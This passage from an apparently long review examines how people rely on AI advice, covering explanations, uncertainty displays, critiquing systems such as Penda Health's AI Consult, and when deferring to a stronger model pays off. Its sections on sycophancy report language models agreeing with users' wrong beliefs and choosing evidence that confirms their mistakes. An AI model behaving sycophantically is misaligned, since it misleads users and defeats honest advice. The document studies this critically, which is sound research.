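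The participants then tried the same questions again with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking the assistant to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and changed a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. In two of those three, ChatGPT gave the right answer the second time. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer or gave more information, although a model can also repeat a wrong answer.

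Follow-up questions did sometimes help people catch errors. One person noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for the launch of Tesla's first car, checked the details over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. Another initially accepted a calculation based on the wrong size for a Go board, then found the error by checking sources.

The larger experiment suggests that good explanations discourage follow-up questions. When the assistant gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. With an explanation, 27.6% did. A fluent explanation can therefore satisfy people before they ask a question that might have exposed the error.

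### When the assistant admits doubt

An assistant that opens with "I am not sure" when it is likely to be wrong gives users a reason to hesitate. In their first experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's answers poorly from its ordinary explanations. They then tested statements of uncertainty with another 179 people, varying how sure the model claimed to be and how much it wrote. The shortest responses, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

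People had less confidence in an answer when it was worded with more doubt. They also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have put more confidence in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest responses. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was.

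The researchers then picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People judged the model's answers more accurately in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

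People who are warned that an answer is unreliable may still be unable to find a better one. These participants knew little about the topics and had to choose an answer. The same warning would be more useful to a technician who can take another reading or a doctor who can order a test.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave people a way to check. They had 192 people without medical jobs answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Everyone could open the links in an answer or search the web. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of 48:

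- One group saw no measure of uncertainty.
- Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer.
- A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each.
- The last saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

None of the uncertainty displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading the words to show uncertainty raised agreement with the assistant, from 82.7% to 88.6% when it was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong.

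The diagram had a different drawback. People who saw it opened links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% among those shown no measure of uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had already summarised the key information. The breakdown of the arguments seems to have replaced checking, much as an explanation replaced follow-up questions in Kim's experiment.

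This study tested the signals that current methods produce, so it cannot show what a perfect warning would achieve. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, which are often too confident when a model is wrong. The wording of a warning may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

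### An assistant that agrees with the user

Unlike any expert system, language models also tend to be sycophantic. They agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them, even when the users are wrong. The pump program had nowhere for the technician to type an opinion, so it could not adjust its advice to suit one. A technician convinced that the relay was broken might misread a meter and enter a false reading, but the program would still apply the same rules.

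Sycophancy can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed with a mathematical argument. Suppose a user has some initial evidence d₀ and a guess h\* about how the world works. The user tells the assistant the guess and receives a new piece of evidence, d₁. The user then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, to each possible explanation h:

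p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Users are right to treat an assistant's evidence as independent support for their guess, h\*, if the assistant picks evidence that reflects the world. But a sycophantic assistant picks evidence that fits the guess, and users still treat it the same way.

A small example shows how strong the effect can be. A user has to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and thinks it is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any three even numbers". The second is correct. If sequences can use only even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats allowed, 8 satisfy the first rule and 1,000 satisfy the second.

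The user suggests the first rule, and the assistant offers 8-10-12. The chance of drawing this sequence at random is 1 in 8 under the first rule and 1 in 1,000 under the second. A user who starts out 50% confident in the first rule, which is wrong, and updates by Bayes' rule would therefore become about 99% confident in it. If the assistant had instead picked any three even numbers at random, there would have been a 99.2% chance that they would rule out the user's guess.

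A user who starts by suggesting the correct rule will usually become sure of it. Across many users who begin undecided, nearly all become certain, but the average belief in each rule stays at exactly 50%, so the group is no closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people and an assistant based on GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and received a new sequence in each of two further rounds. The correct rule was again that all three numbers are even.

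| How the assistant behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Participants did worst with the assistant's default behaviour, which raised their confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic instructions did. They did somewhat better with the assistant that praised them, so praise does not seem to have been the main problem. The choice of examples probably mattered more, although the difference between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it was small enough to be due to chance.

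At least in the conditions where the researchers controlled the sequences, every sequence had to obey the true rule, so a participant who checked them for errors would have found none. Sycophancy therefore differs from ordinary over-reliance, in which a user adopts the machine's mistake. With sycophancy, the user is already mistaken, and the assistant supplies accurate evidence that makes the mistake look correct.

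The rule game is artificial, and an assistant asked to run it might reasonably produce examples that test the player's guess. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied a more practical task, in which beginners used an assistant to find faults in machine-learning programs. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions, led them to rely on it too much and left them with worse results. Most did not notice the sycophancy.

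Naveed and Fain (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They first tested how well GPT-5.4-mini stood by correct answers under different instructions when a simulated user repeatedly challenged it. Its accuracy was 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

In two experiments, these large differences mostly did not affect users much. In the first, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The version of the assistant made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, although the accuracy-first version was more likely than the default to make them less confident. In the second, 198 people wrote emails and received feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not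 differ significantly between versions.

Neither task had a clear wrong belief for the assistant to reinforce. Together with the rule game and the debugging study, these results suggest that sycophancy does most harm when a user starts with a specific mistake and needs someone to challenge it. But users may not welcome the challenge. Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiments rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so a company that trains its models to earn high ratings could make them more sycophantic.

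Sycophancy also complicates the advice to form a view before consulting an assistant. Batista and Griffiths cite Wang and colleagues, who found that simply stating a wrong belief, as in "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average. A technician who suspects the relay will therefore get a more independent opinion by asking "what could stop this pump?" than "it's the relay, isn't it?"

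### A new effect or an old one made larger?

Fluent explanation mainly enlarges an effect already found in experiments of the 1990s, when explanations made auditors more willing to accept a program's advice. Explanations now do the same for users of language models, so those experiments correctly predicted the direction of the effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from automated systems: they overlook signs of an error, or they consider the system's judgement better than their own. Both applied to rule-based programs, and fluent text plausibly strengthens both by making errors harder to notice and by sounding expert.

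It is uncertain how much larger the effect is with language models than it was with expert systems. In Kim's experiment, an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percentage points without sources and 9 points with them. People already accepted most of the wrong answers without an explanation, which limited how far acceptance could rise. Measuring the difference directly would require giving similar people the same wrong advice, as a list of rules for some and as fluent prose for others.

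People also see far more explanations than they used to. A MYCIN user had to type "why" to get one. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation on such programs, found differences between explanations that appeared automatically and those that users had to request. It suggested that even a single keystroke could affect whether people looked at an explanation. Language models add an explanation to almost every answer. Even if each one is slightly more persuasive than an expert system's, the total effect on users could be much greater.

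Sycophancy, on the other hand, is new. Nobody could have predicted it from the old studies, because the programs in them gave the same advice whatever the user believed. An assistant's ability to argue back is also largely new.

The old hope that better justifications would help users reject bad advice has not held up well. Giving users evidence from outside the model looks more promising, but that evidence has to be easy to use. Most people in Kim's experiment never opened a link, so designers might do better to show the relevant passage of a manual or medical guideline next to the answer, where users would be less likely to miss a contradiction.

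## Does commenting on the user's answer work better than supplying one?

Explanations did little to help users reject bad advice, so some builders of expert systems turned to critiquing designs, in which the user proposes an answer and the program then comments on it. The user forms a view of the problem before seeing any suggestion that might shape it, as an early suggestion did for the pilots. The user also no longer has to accept or reject a solution they had no part in producing, which was half of the double bind Woods described. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, writes that such a program can suggest improvements to the user's proposal, warn about its risks, and offer alternatives.

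### How a critic works

*Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) described ATTENDING, an early program that critiqued a doctor's plan for anaesthetising a patient. Trainee anaesthetists used it experimentally. Miller thought that a program which simulates a doctor's decisions ends up telling doctors how to practise medicine. ATTENDING instead discussed the risks of the doctor's own plan and how reducing one risk might increase another.

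Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, sets out how a typical critic works:

1. The user enters a description of the problem and a proposed solution.
2. The program works out its own solution from its rules.
3. It compares the two and ignores differences too small to matter.
4. It turns the remaining differences into comments, which may report an error, point out a gap or suggest an alternative.

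ATTENDING commented on the doctor's plan by breaking it down into goals and subgoals, then checking each one from the top down against its own solution.

Comparative critiquing, as Irandoust calls it, means that a program produces its own solution and compares the user's with it. This works badly when a problem has several good solutions, because the program may flag a plan merely for being different. It may also be able to show that its own solution is good but unable to explain what is wrong with the user's. An analytical critic avoids these problems by checking the user's work against a list of known faults instead of producing a solution. Spelling checkers work this way, as did JANUS, a program for kitchen designers that looked for undesirable arrangements of units but could not design a kitchen.

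Neither kind of critic removes brittleness. Suppose the technician with the empty tank types "refill the tank" into a comparative critic that has the three pump rules. Those rules lead to replacing the relay, so the program marks a correct answer as wrong. If the technician types "replace the relay", the program marks it as right, and the technician becomes more confident in a mistake. An analytical critic could contain the rule "before replacing a relay, check whether a safety switch has turned it off", but only if its designers had thought of float switches. Otherwise it would display no comment, and the technician might take that for approval.

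The critic does change the technician's starting point. Someone who has already entered the tank as their answer has an explanation to weigh against the program's objection. This helps only if the user has an idea to propose. Irandoust notes that designers intended critics for people who already had the relevant skill and needed a reminder to apply it.

### Direct comparisons, old and new

The best-known tests of critiquing involved technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. A technologist mixes a patient's serum with several red-cell samples, each carrying known surface molecules, and works out from the reactions which antibodies the patient has. One antibody can hide another, and a mistake can make a transfusion dangerous.

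Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used a critiquing program with others who had no decision support. Those with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four cases (p < 0.000005). This is strong evidence that a critic can be better than no help, but it does not show whether a program that diagnosed the cases for them would have helped as much.

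*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) reports a pilot study that came closer to answering this question. It compared two roles for the computer with 32 certified technologists. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the other, technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer monitored and commented on their work. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer did parts of the work for them.

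The pilot gives qualified support to the old ranking of designs. A 29% increase could mean 40 errors instead of 31, and a few difficult cases could produce a gap that size in a group of 32. The computer also completed only parts of the analysis, so the study did not test a machine that supplies the whole answer.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes the nearest modern equivalent, an experiment that used a language model. People chose exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, to suit a given investor. One assistant, RecommendAI, proposed a set of funds with a short explanation for each. Another, ExtendAI, first asked people to describe their own plan and reasons, then added feedback to what they had written.

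People using ExtendAI ended up with slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. RecommendAI users tended to judge each recommendation separately, with less sense of how it would affect the whole portfolio, and wondered whether to trust it. Trust was less of a concern with ExtendAI because people could see how each comment related to their own reasoning. ExtendAI users also seemed to feel more responsible for the result, whereas RecommendAI users tended to blame the AI when they were dissatisfied.

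The advantage was small, however, and people's preferences were evenly split. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and was easier to act on. ExtendAI was mostly limited to building on ideas people already had, and some found writing out their reasoning hard work. An investment plan has no single right answer, so the experiment shows little about whether critiquing helps people reject advice that is plainly wrong.

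### Help with the steps instead of the solution

Zhang and Reicherts treat critiquing as one form of what they call process-oriented support, in which the machine helps with the hardest part of a task but leaves the solution to the user. Most of their evidence comes from their own studies. In one, people became more over-reliant on a machine that recommended whole solutions, even when they used it only in short sessions spread over a longer period. In two others, people judged recommendations fairly well on easy decisions but relied on them far too much on hard ones.

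They also interviewed professional pilots, who said that they would not follow an AI blindly but rejected the idea of having to check every recommendation. They would therefore have to filter the recommendations by deciding which ones to check. Checking a complete solution is a separate task that the pilot has to fit in when workload is already high, and it gets harder as the decision gets more complex.

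One study tested a table for pilots who had to divert to another airport. It gathered the relevant information and highlighted possible problems at each airport. The table led to less over-reliance than a recommended airport did, and decisions took about as long. Pilots decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation, because they had been following the situation in the table and no longer needed a long check when the recommendation appeared.

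That last result complicates the old ranking because it suggests that supplying an answer does less harm, and can save time, if the user has been working on the problem. Whether the user works on the problem first may therefore matter more than whether the machine states a solution.

### Is it enough to answer first?

Designers can choose to copy just the first half of critiquing by making users commit to an answer before the machine shows its own. The machine then doesn't comment on the user's answer. Requiring this initial answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept advice.

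The dermatologists described earlier committed to an answer before seeing the assistant's, but they still switched to its answer in 35% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Committing first evidently does not prevent over-reliance. The experiment cannot show whether it reduces over-reliance, because no group saw the assistant's answer first.

Committing to an answer first may also increase under-reliance, because people can become attached to it. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a machine that was right adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Zhang and Reicherts similarly report that when ExtendAI's feedback came too late, people had settled on a plan and struggled to accommodate suggestions that did not fit it. Zhang and Reicherts think feedback is best given when the user has a rough idea and is still weighing the arguments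 for and against it. For example, a technician would get comments after typing "I suspect the relay because the motor is dead" but before ordering the part.

### From formal plans to ordinary notes

Old critiquing systems needed the user's plan in a form they could break down and compare with their rules. Someone also had to write those rules, including rules about which departures from the standard solution were acceptable. Irandoust cites two researchers who suggested that these systems had not caught on, although people liked the idea, because the rules required such complex knowledge in fields like medical diagnosis.

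A language model removes much of that obstacle. It can read the notes doctors already write, including their reasons for a decision, and comment on almost any disease. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, shows the change within one organisation. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who treat everything from coughs to heart disease after three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship.

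Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three generations of help at Penda:

- In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The reminders did nothing for the many conditions they did not cover.
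- In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored comments that were correct and useful.
- In January 2025, Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background of every visit without being asked.

In the third version, the language model GPT-4o reads everything entered so far whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines. It returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red means a serious problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

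Penda also found that timing mattered. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and felt uncomfortable withdrawing them. Commenting before the clinician had finished writing was no better, because the record was still incomplete.

### AI Consult in the clinics

Researchers usually judge medical language models on past records, as Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. Korom and colleagues instead studied 39,849 live visits at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians AI Consult, a language-model tool that shows alerts. For the other clinicians, the model ran invisibly, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records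 of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period of the study, which began after a month of familiarisation, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reported figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

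These results come from a panel of doctors who read the records but never saw the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490), and fuller notes can make the same care look better. The panel also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. But it found fewer unsuitable prescriptions among clinicians with the tool, which longer notes are less likely to explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

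The comments had little effect by themselves. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. At the start, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach others, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

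This pressure helped clinicians use good comments, but it could do harm where the comments are less reliable. A clinician who knows that managers count unresolved alerts has a reason to give in to a wrong one, which brings back the double bind.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers added no incentives to follow the tool. They measured patient outcomes by counting treatment failures, as judged by experts, within 14 days of the visit.

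Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of other patients. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjusting for this and for differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%. The uncertainty around that estimate ranges from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial found no reliable benefit. Failures were rarer than expected, which made a small benefit hard to detect. The researchers estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

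Experts rated the records of the group with AI Consult as better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the correct use of antibiotics, the treatment of high blood pressure and the diagnosis of malnutrition did not differ reliably between the groups. Most primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, so many of the corrected mistakes may not have affected recovery within two weeks. Some probably did matter. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

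Both studies, like the 1995 blood-bank experiment, compared a critic with no critic. Neither compared AI Consult with a language model that supplied a diagnosis from the start. They show that critiquing can work in busy clinics and across a wide range of diseases, but not that it works better than giving answers.

### A mistaken comment

A system that comments on a user's answer can persuade the user to abandon a correct one, and a language model can do so with a fluent argument. In the study by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Even if clinicians had followed every alert, bad advice would have influenced about 4% of these visits.

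Ignoring good advice was the more common problem. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice, since clinicians rejected it entirely in only 232 cases. As most of the alerts were sound, the most likely explanation is that clinicians often acted on one part of a comment and neglected another.

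This is the reverse of what happened in the puzzle experiments, where people accepted about 80% of the wrong advice they consulted. The clinicians had already made a decision when the comment arrived, had a patient waiting, and would have had to redo some of their work. People in the puzzle experiments needed an answer and could copy the one they were given. A critic seems to shift errors from over-reliance towards under-reliance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the machine is right, and the clinicians' system usually was.

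In one case, unheeded alerts may have had severe consequences. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month of Korom's study. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts did not yet appear reliably on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The researchers examined all 12 safety reports from the study and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

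A critic can also mislead by not objecting. Korom and colleagues compared the last colour that AI Consult assigned to each part of a visit with the panel's judgement of it:

| Part of the visit | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

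The colours were informative about everything except tests, where they were no better than guessing. But the panel found errors in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments that had a green tick. Penda added the tick to save time, because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. Clinicians would be wrong to read it as confirmation that their decision was correct.

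A critic sometimes makes no comment because it lacks information. In three of the 12 safety reports, AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. Unlike the pump technician, clinicians can type anything, but if they leave something out, a critic that reads their notes can at most point out that expected information is missing.

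A language model receives the user's opinion along with the facts, and its tendency to agree with users could make its criticism too lenient. Designers could reduce this risk by having the model assess the case before it receives the user's diagnosis and then compare the two, as comparative critics did.

### Too many alerts

Users learn to ignore a critic that objects too often. In early tests, AI Consult gave red alerts for real gaps in the patient's history. Acting on them all would have required Penda's clinicians to change how they recorded histories too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. In another early version, acknowledging one alert triggered a check of an unfinished section, which produced another alert. Even after these fixes, some clinicians complained that they were interrupted too often. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording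 that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

The threshold is hard to set because the right setting depends on the user as well as the machine. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. It reviews 100 plans from a newcomer, 20 of them flawed, and 100 from a specialist, 5 of them flawed. Both people act on half of the correct alerts, which fixes the plan, and on 30% of the false ones, which spoils it.

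| | Newcomer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Sound plans flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| Share of alerts that are justified | 67% | 30% |
| Plans fixed | 8 | 2 |
| Plans spoiled | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Net change in sound plans | +5.6 | −0.9 |

The same critic helps the newcomer and slightly harms the specialist. Most of the alerts the specialist sees are mistaken, so the specialist will probably start to dismiss them all, including the four that matter. A critic for specialists should therefore object only when it is very likely to be right.

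The Nairobi clinics are closer to the newcomer's column. The panel found errors in more than a third of diagnoses made without the tool, and very few red alerts were bad advice. The same settings would probably bring a smaller gain in a hospital department where specialists make few mistakes. If Penda's clinicians improve with practice, the remaining alerts will also tend to become less reliable, and Penda may need to raise its threshold again.

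Comments also take time. In Korom's study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, and the difference was larger in visits where the model ran many times. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in that trial were under less pressure to respond to alerts, which may explain the shorter visits and weaker results, but the studies also differed in other ways.

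### Users who want the answer anyway

ATTENDING's users had to propose a plan. A language-model assistant will usually give an answer to anyone who asks, so critiquing will happen only if users choose it or the software enforces it. Many users will not choose it. About half of the people in the investment experiment preferred to receive recommendations, and in a trial run of Shen and Tamkin's study, a third of the programmers who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway.

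People can also use a critic to get answers. Someone who has to enter a diagnosis first can type the first idea that comes to mind and wait for the correction. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four programmers who repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code learned less than any other group. They had technically done the work first, but they left the reasoning to the assistant. People could use AI Consult the same way, because each response includes a suggested action.

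The evidence from Nairobi suggests that clinicians did not start writing careless first drafts and relying on the alerts, at least over eleven weeks. If they had, the share of visits in which at least one section's first check came back red should have risen. It fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared.

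Penda's clinicians may partly have learned to avoid the model's flags by writing fuller notes, but their first drafts of treatment plans improved too. This is a hopeful contrast with the programmers who let an assistant write their code. People often learn by practising a task and then hearing about their mistakes, and Bainbridge's argument about lost skill applies much less to clinicians who still make every diagnosis. No one has yet checked whether Penda's clinicians do better when the tool is switched off.

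### Does the old ranking of designs still hold?

Researchers have seldom compared the two approaches directly, but the results so far have favored commenting. Technologists made more errors when a program did parts of their work than when it commented, investors did slightly better with feedback than with recommendations, and pilots relied less on a machine that highlighted problems than on one that named an airport. However, the study of technologists was preliminary, the investors' task had no right answers, and the study of pilots used neither a language model nor, strictly speaking, a critic. None of these studies justifies a prediction about how large the advantage is.

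The results also conflict on what critiquing achieves. In the blood-bank studies, a critiquing system reduced wrong diagnoses, the outcome that matters in a laboratory. AI Consult improved written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reliably improve patients' health. Supplying answers can also help considerably. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when they saw the assistant's answers, though they too had answered first.

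The reason for preferring critics has partly changed. Builders of expert systems turned to critiquing because their programs were brittle and a competent user could make up for what the rules left out. A language model has far fewer gaps of that kind, and the problem at Penda was often that the clinician ignored good advice. The stronger reason now is that critiquing keeps users thinking about the problem and practising their skill. This benefit matters less to someone who needs a single answer quickly, and critiquing doesn't help someone who cannot propose an answer. A homeowner who has no idea why a pump has stopped can only give a critic a guess, and might learn more from a list of possible causes and how to check them.

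A decisive test would give the same language model to similar people in three forms: one that answers first, one that answers after the user has committed to an answer, and one that only comments on the user's reasoning. It would need both cases where the model is wrong and cases where it is right, because comments that people ignore would look safe when the model is wrong, and only the cases where it is right would show that they don't help.

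## When is it right to defer to a broadly competent model?

The old lessons depended on a competent user often being able to correct the machine. A technician who noticed the empty tank could easily do better than a three-rule pump program. But if a model is right far more often than its user, someone who overrules it will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Designs that encourage people to question the model could then do more harm than good, which is the most serious argument against applying the old lessons to language models.

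Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors make the boldest version of this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), published in the medical journal JAMA. They write that language models already rival or outperform doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect a model alone to do these tasks better than a doctor with a model, because doctors' corrections will probably make the results worse. According to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), one of the four runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. Their reasoning can be right despite these commercial interests, and a little arithmetic shows when it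 is.

### When overruling the model costs more than it gains

Suppose a model is right in a share p of cases. Its user accepts a share a of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice. After rejecting wrong advice, the user finds the right answer with probability r.

The pair can end up right in two ways. The model can be right and the user can accept its advice, which happens in p × a of all cases. Or the model can be wrong, and the user can reject its advice and then find the right answer, which happens in (1 − p) × (1 − w) × r of all cases. Adding the two gives

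joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − w)·r

The formula assumes that rejecting right advice always leads to error. That is true when a question has only one right answer, but too pessimistic when several answers would do, as with many treatment plans.

The table shows the results over 1,000 cases for a hypothetical user who accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and who finds the right answer 60% of the time after rejecting wrong advice.

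| Model's accuracy | Right answers the user spoils | Wrong answers the user fixes | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 90 | 72% |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 75% |
| 95% | 95 | 15 | 87% |

With the weakest model, the user fixes more answers than they spoil, so the pair beats the model. With the strongest, the user has only 50 wrong answers to fix and 950 right ones to spoil. The two effects cancel out at an accuracy of

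p\* = (1 − w)r / [(1 − w)r + (1 − a)]

which is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for this user.

A user cannot beat the strongest model just by getting better at catching errors. If the user caught every wrong answer and always found the right one, but still rejected a tenth of the correct advice, the pair would score only 90.5%. With the original skill at catching errors, the user would have to accept more than 98.4% of correct advice to beat the model.

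The pair in the last row fails Woods's standard for a person and machine together, because the model does better alone. The user may still benefit a great deal. Someone who would be right 60% of the time unaided gains 27 percentage points by using the model, though they would have gained 35 by accepting all its answers.

A user who knows nothing about the subject has an r close to zero, and rejecting the model's advice can only make their answers less accurate than the model's. The exception is a user who calls a specialist when in doubt, because r then depends on the specialist's skill.

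The example also keeps the user's behaviour fixed while the model improves. But people who learn that a model is reliable tend to accept more of its advice, which raises both a and w. Meanwhile, r may fall because a strong model's remaining errors tend to involve hard cases and users who rarely work alone may lose skill.

### Person, model and pair in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, few of which involved language models. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

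In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases drawn from real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

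*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not show why doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, become attached to their first diagnosis, or dismissed good suggestions. "GPT-4 alone" also had human help, because the researchers had repeatedly refined its prompt.

Later trials made the help easier to use. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors only had to paste each case into a customised GPT-4 with the instructions built in. Some saw the model's opinion first, and others answered first. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, up to 10 difficult cases. Those in the AI group answered, saw a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answers. *RareLens* (2026)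 measured how often doctors and a specialised system succeeded at every stage of a rare-disease case.

The table compares these trials with the study of dermatologists described earlier.

| Study | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
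| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The studies used different scores, so the figures are comparable only within a row. In every row, the model alone did best and people without it did worst. Everett's preprint gives two figures for the model alone. In its row, scores did not differ significantly between the model alone and doctors using it, or between doctors who saw the model's opinion first and those who answered first. But doctors who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is evidence against requiring users to commit to an answer first.

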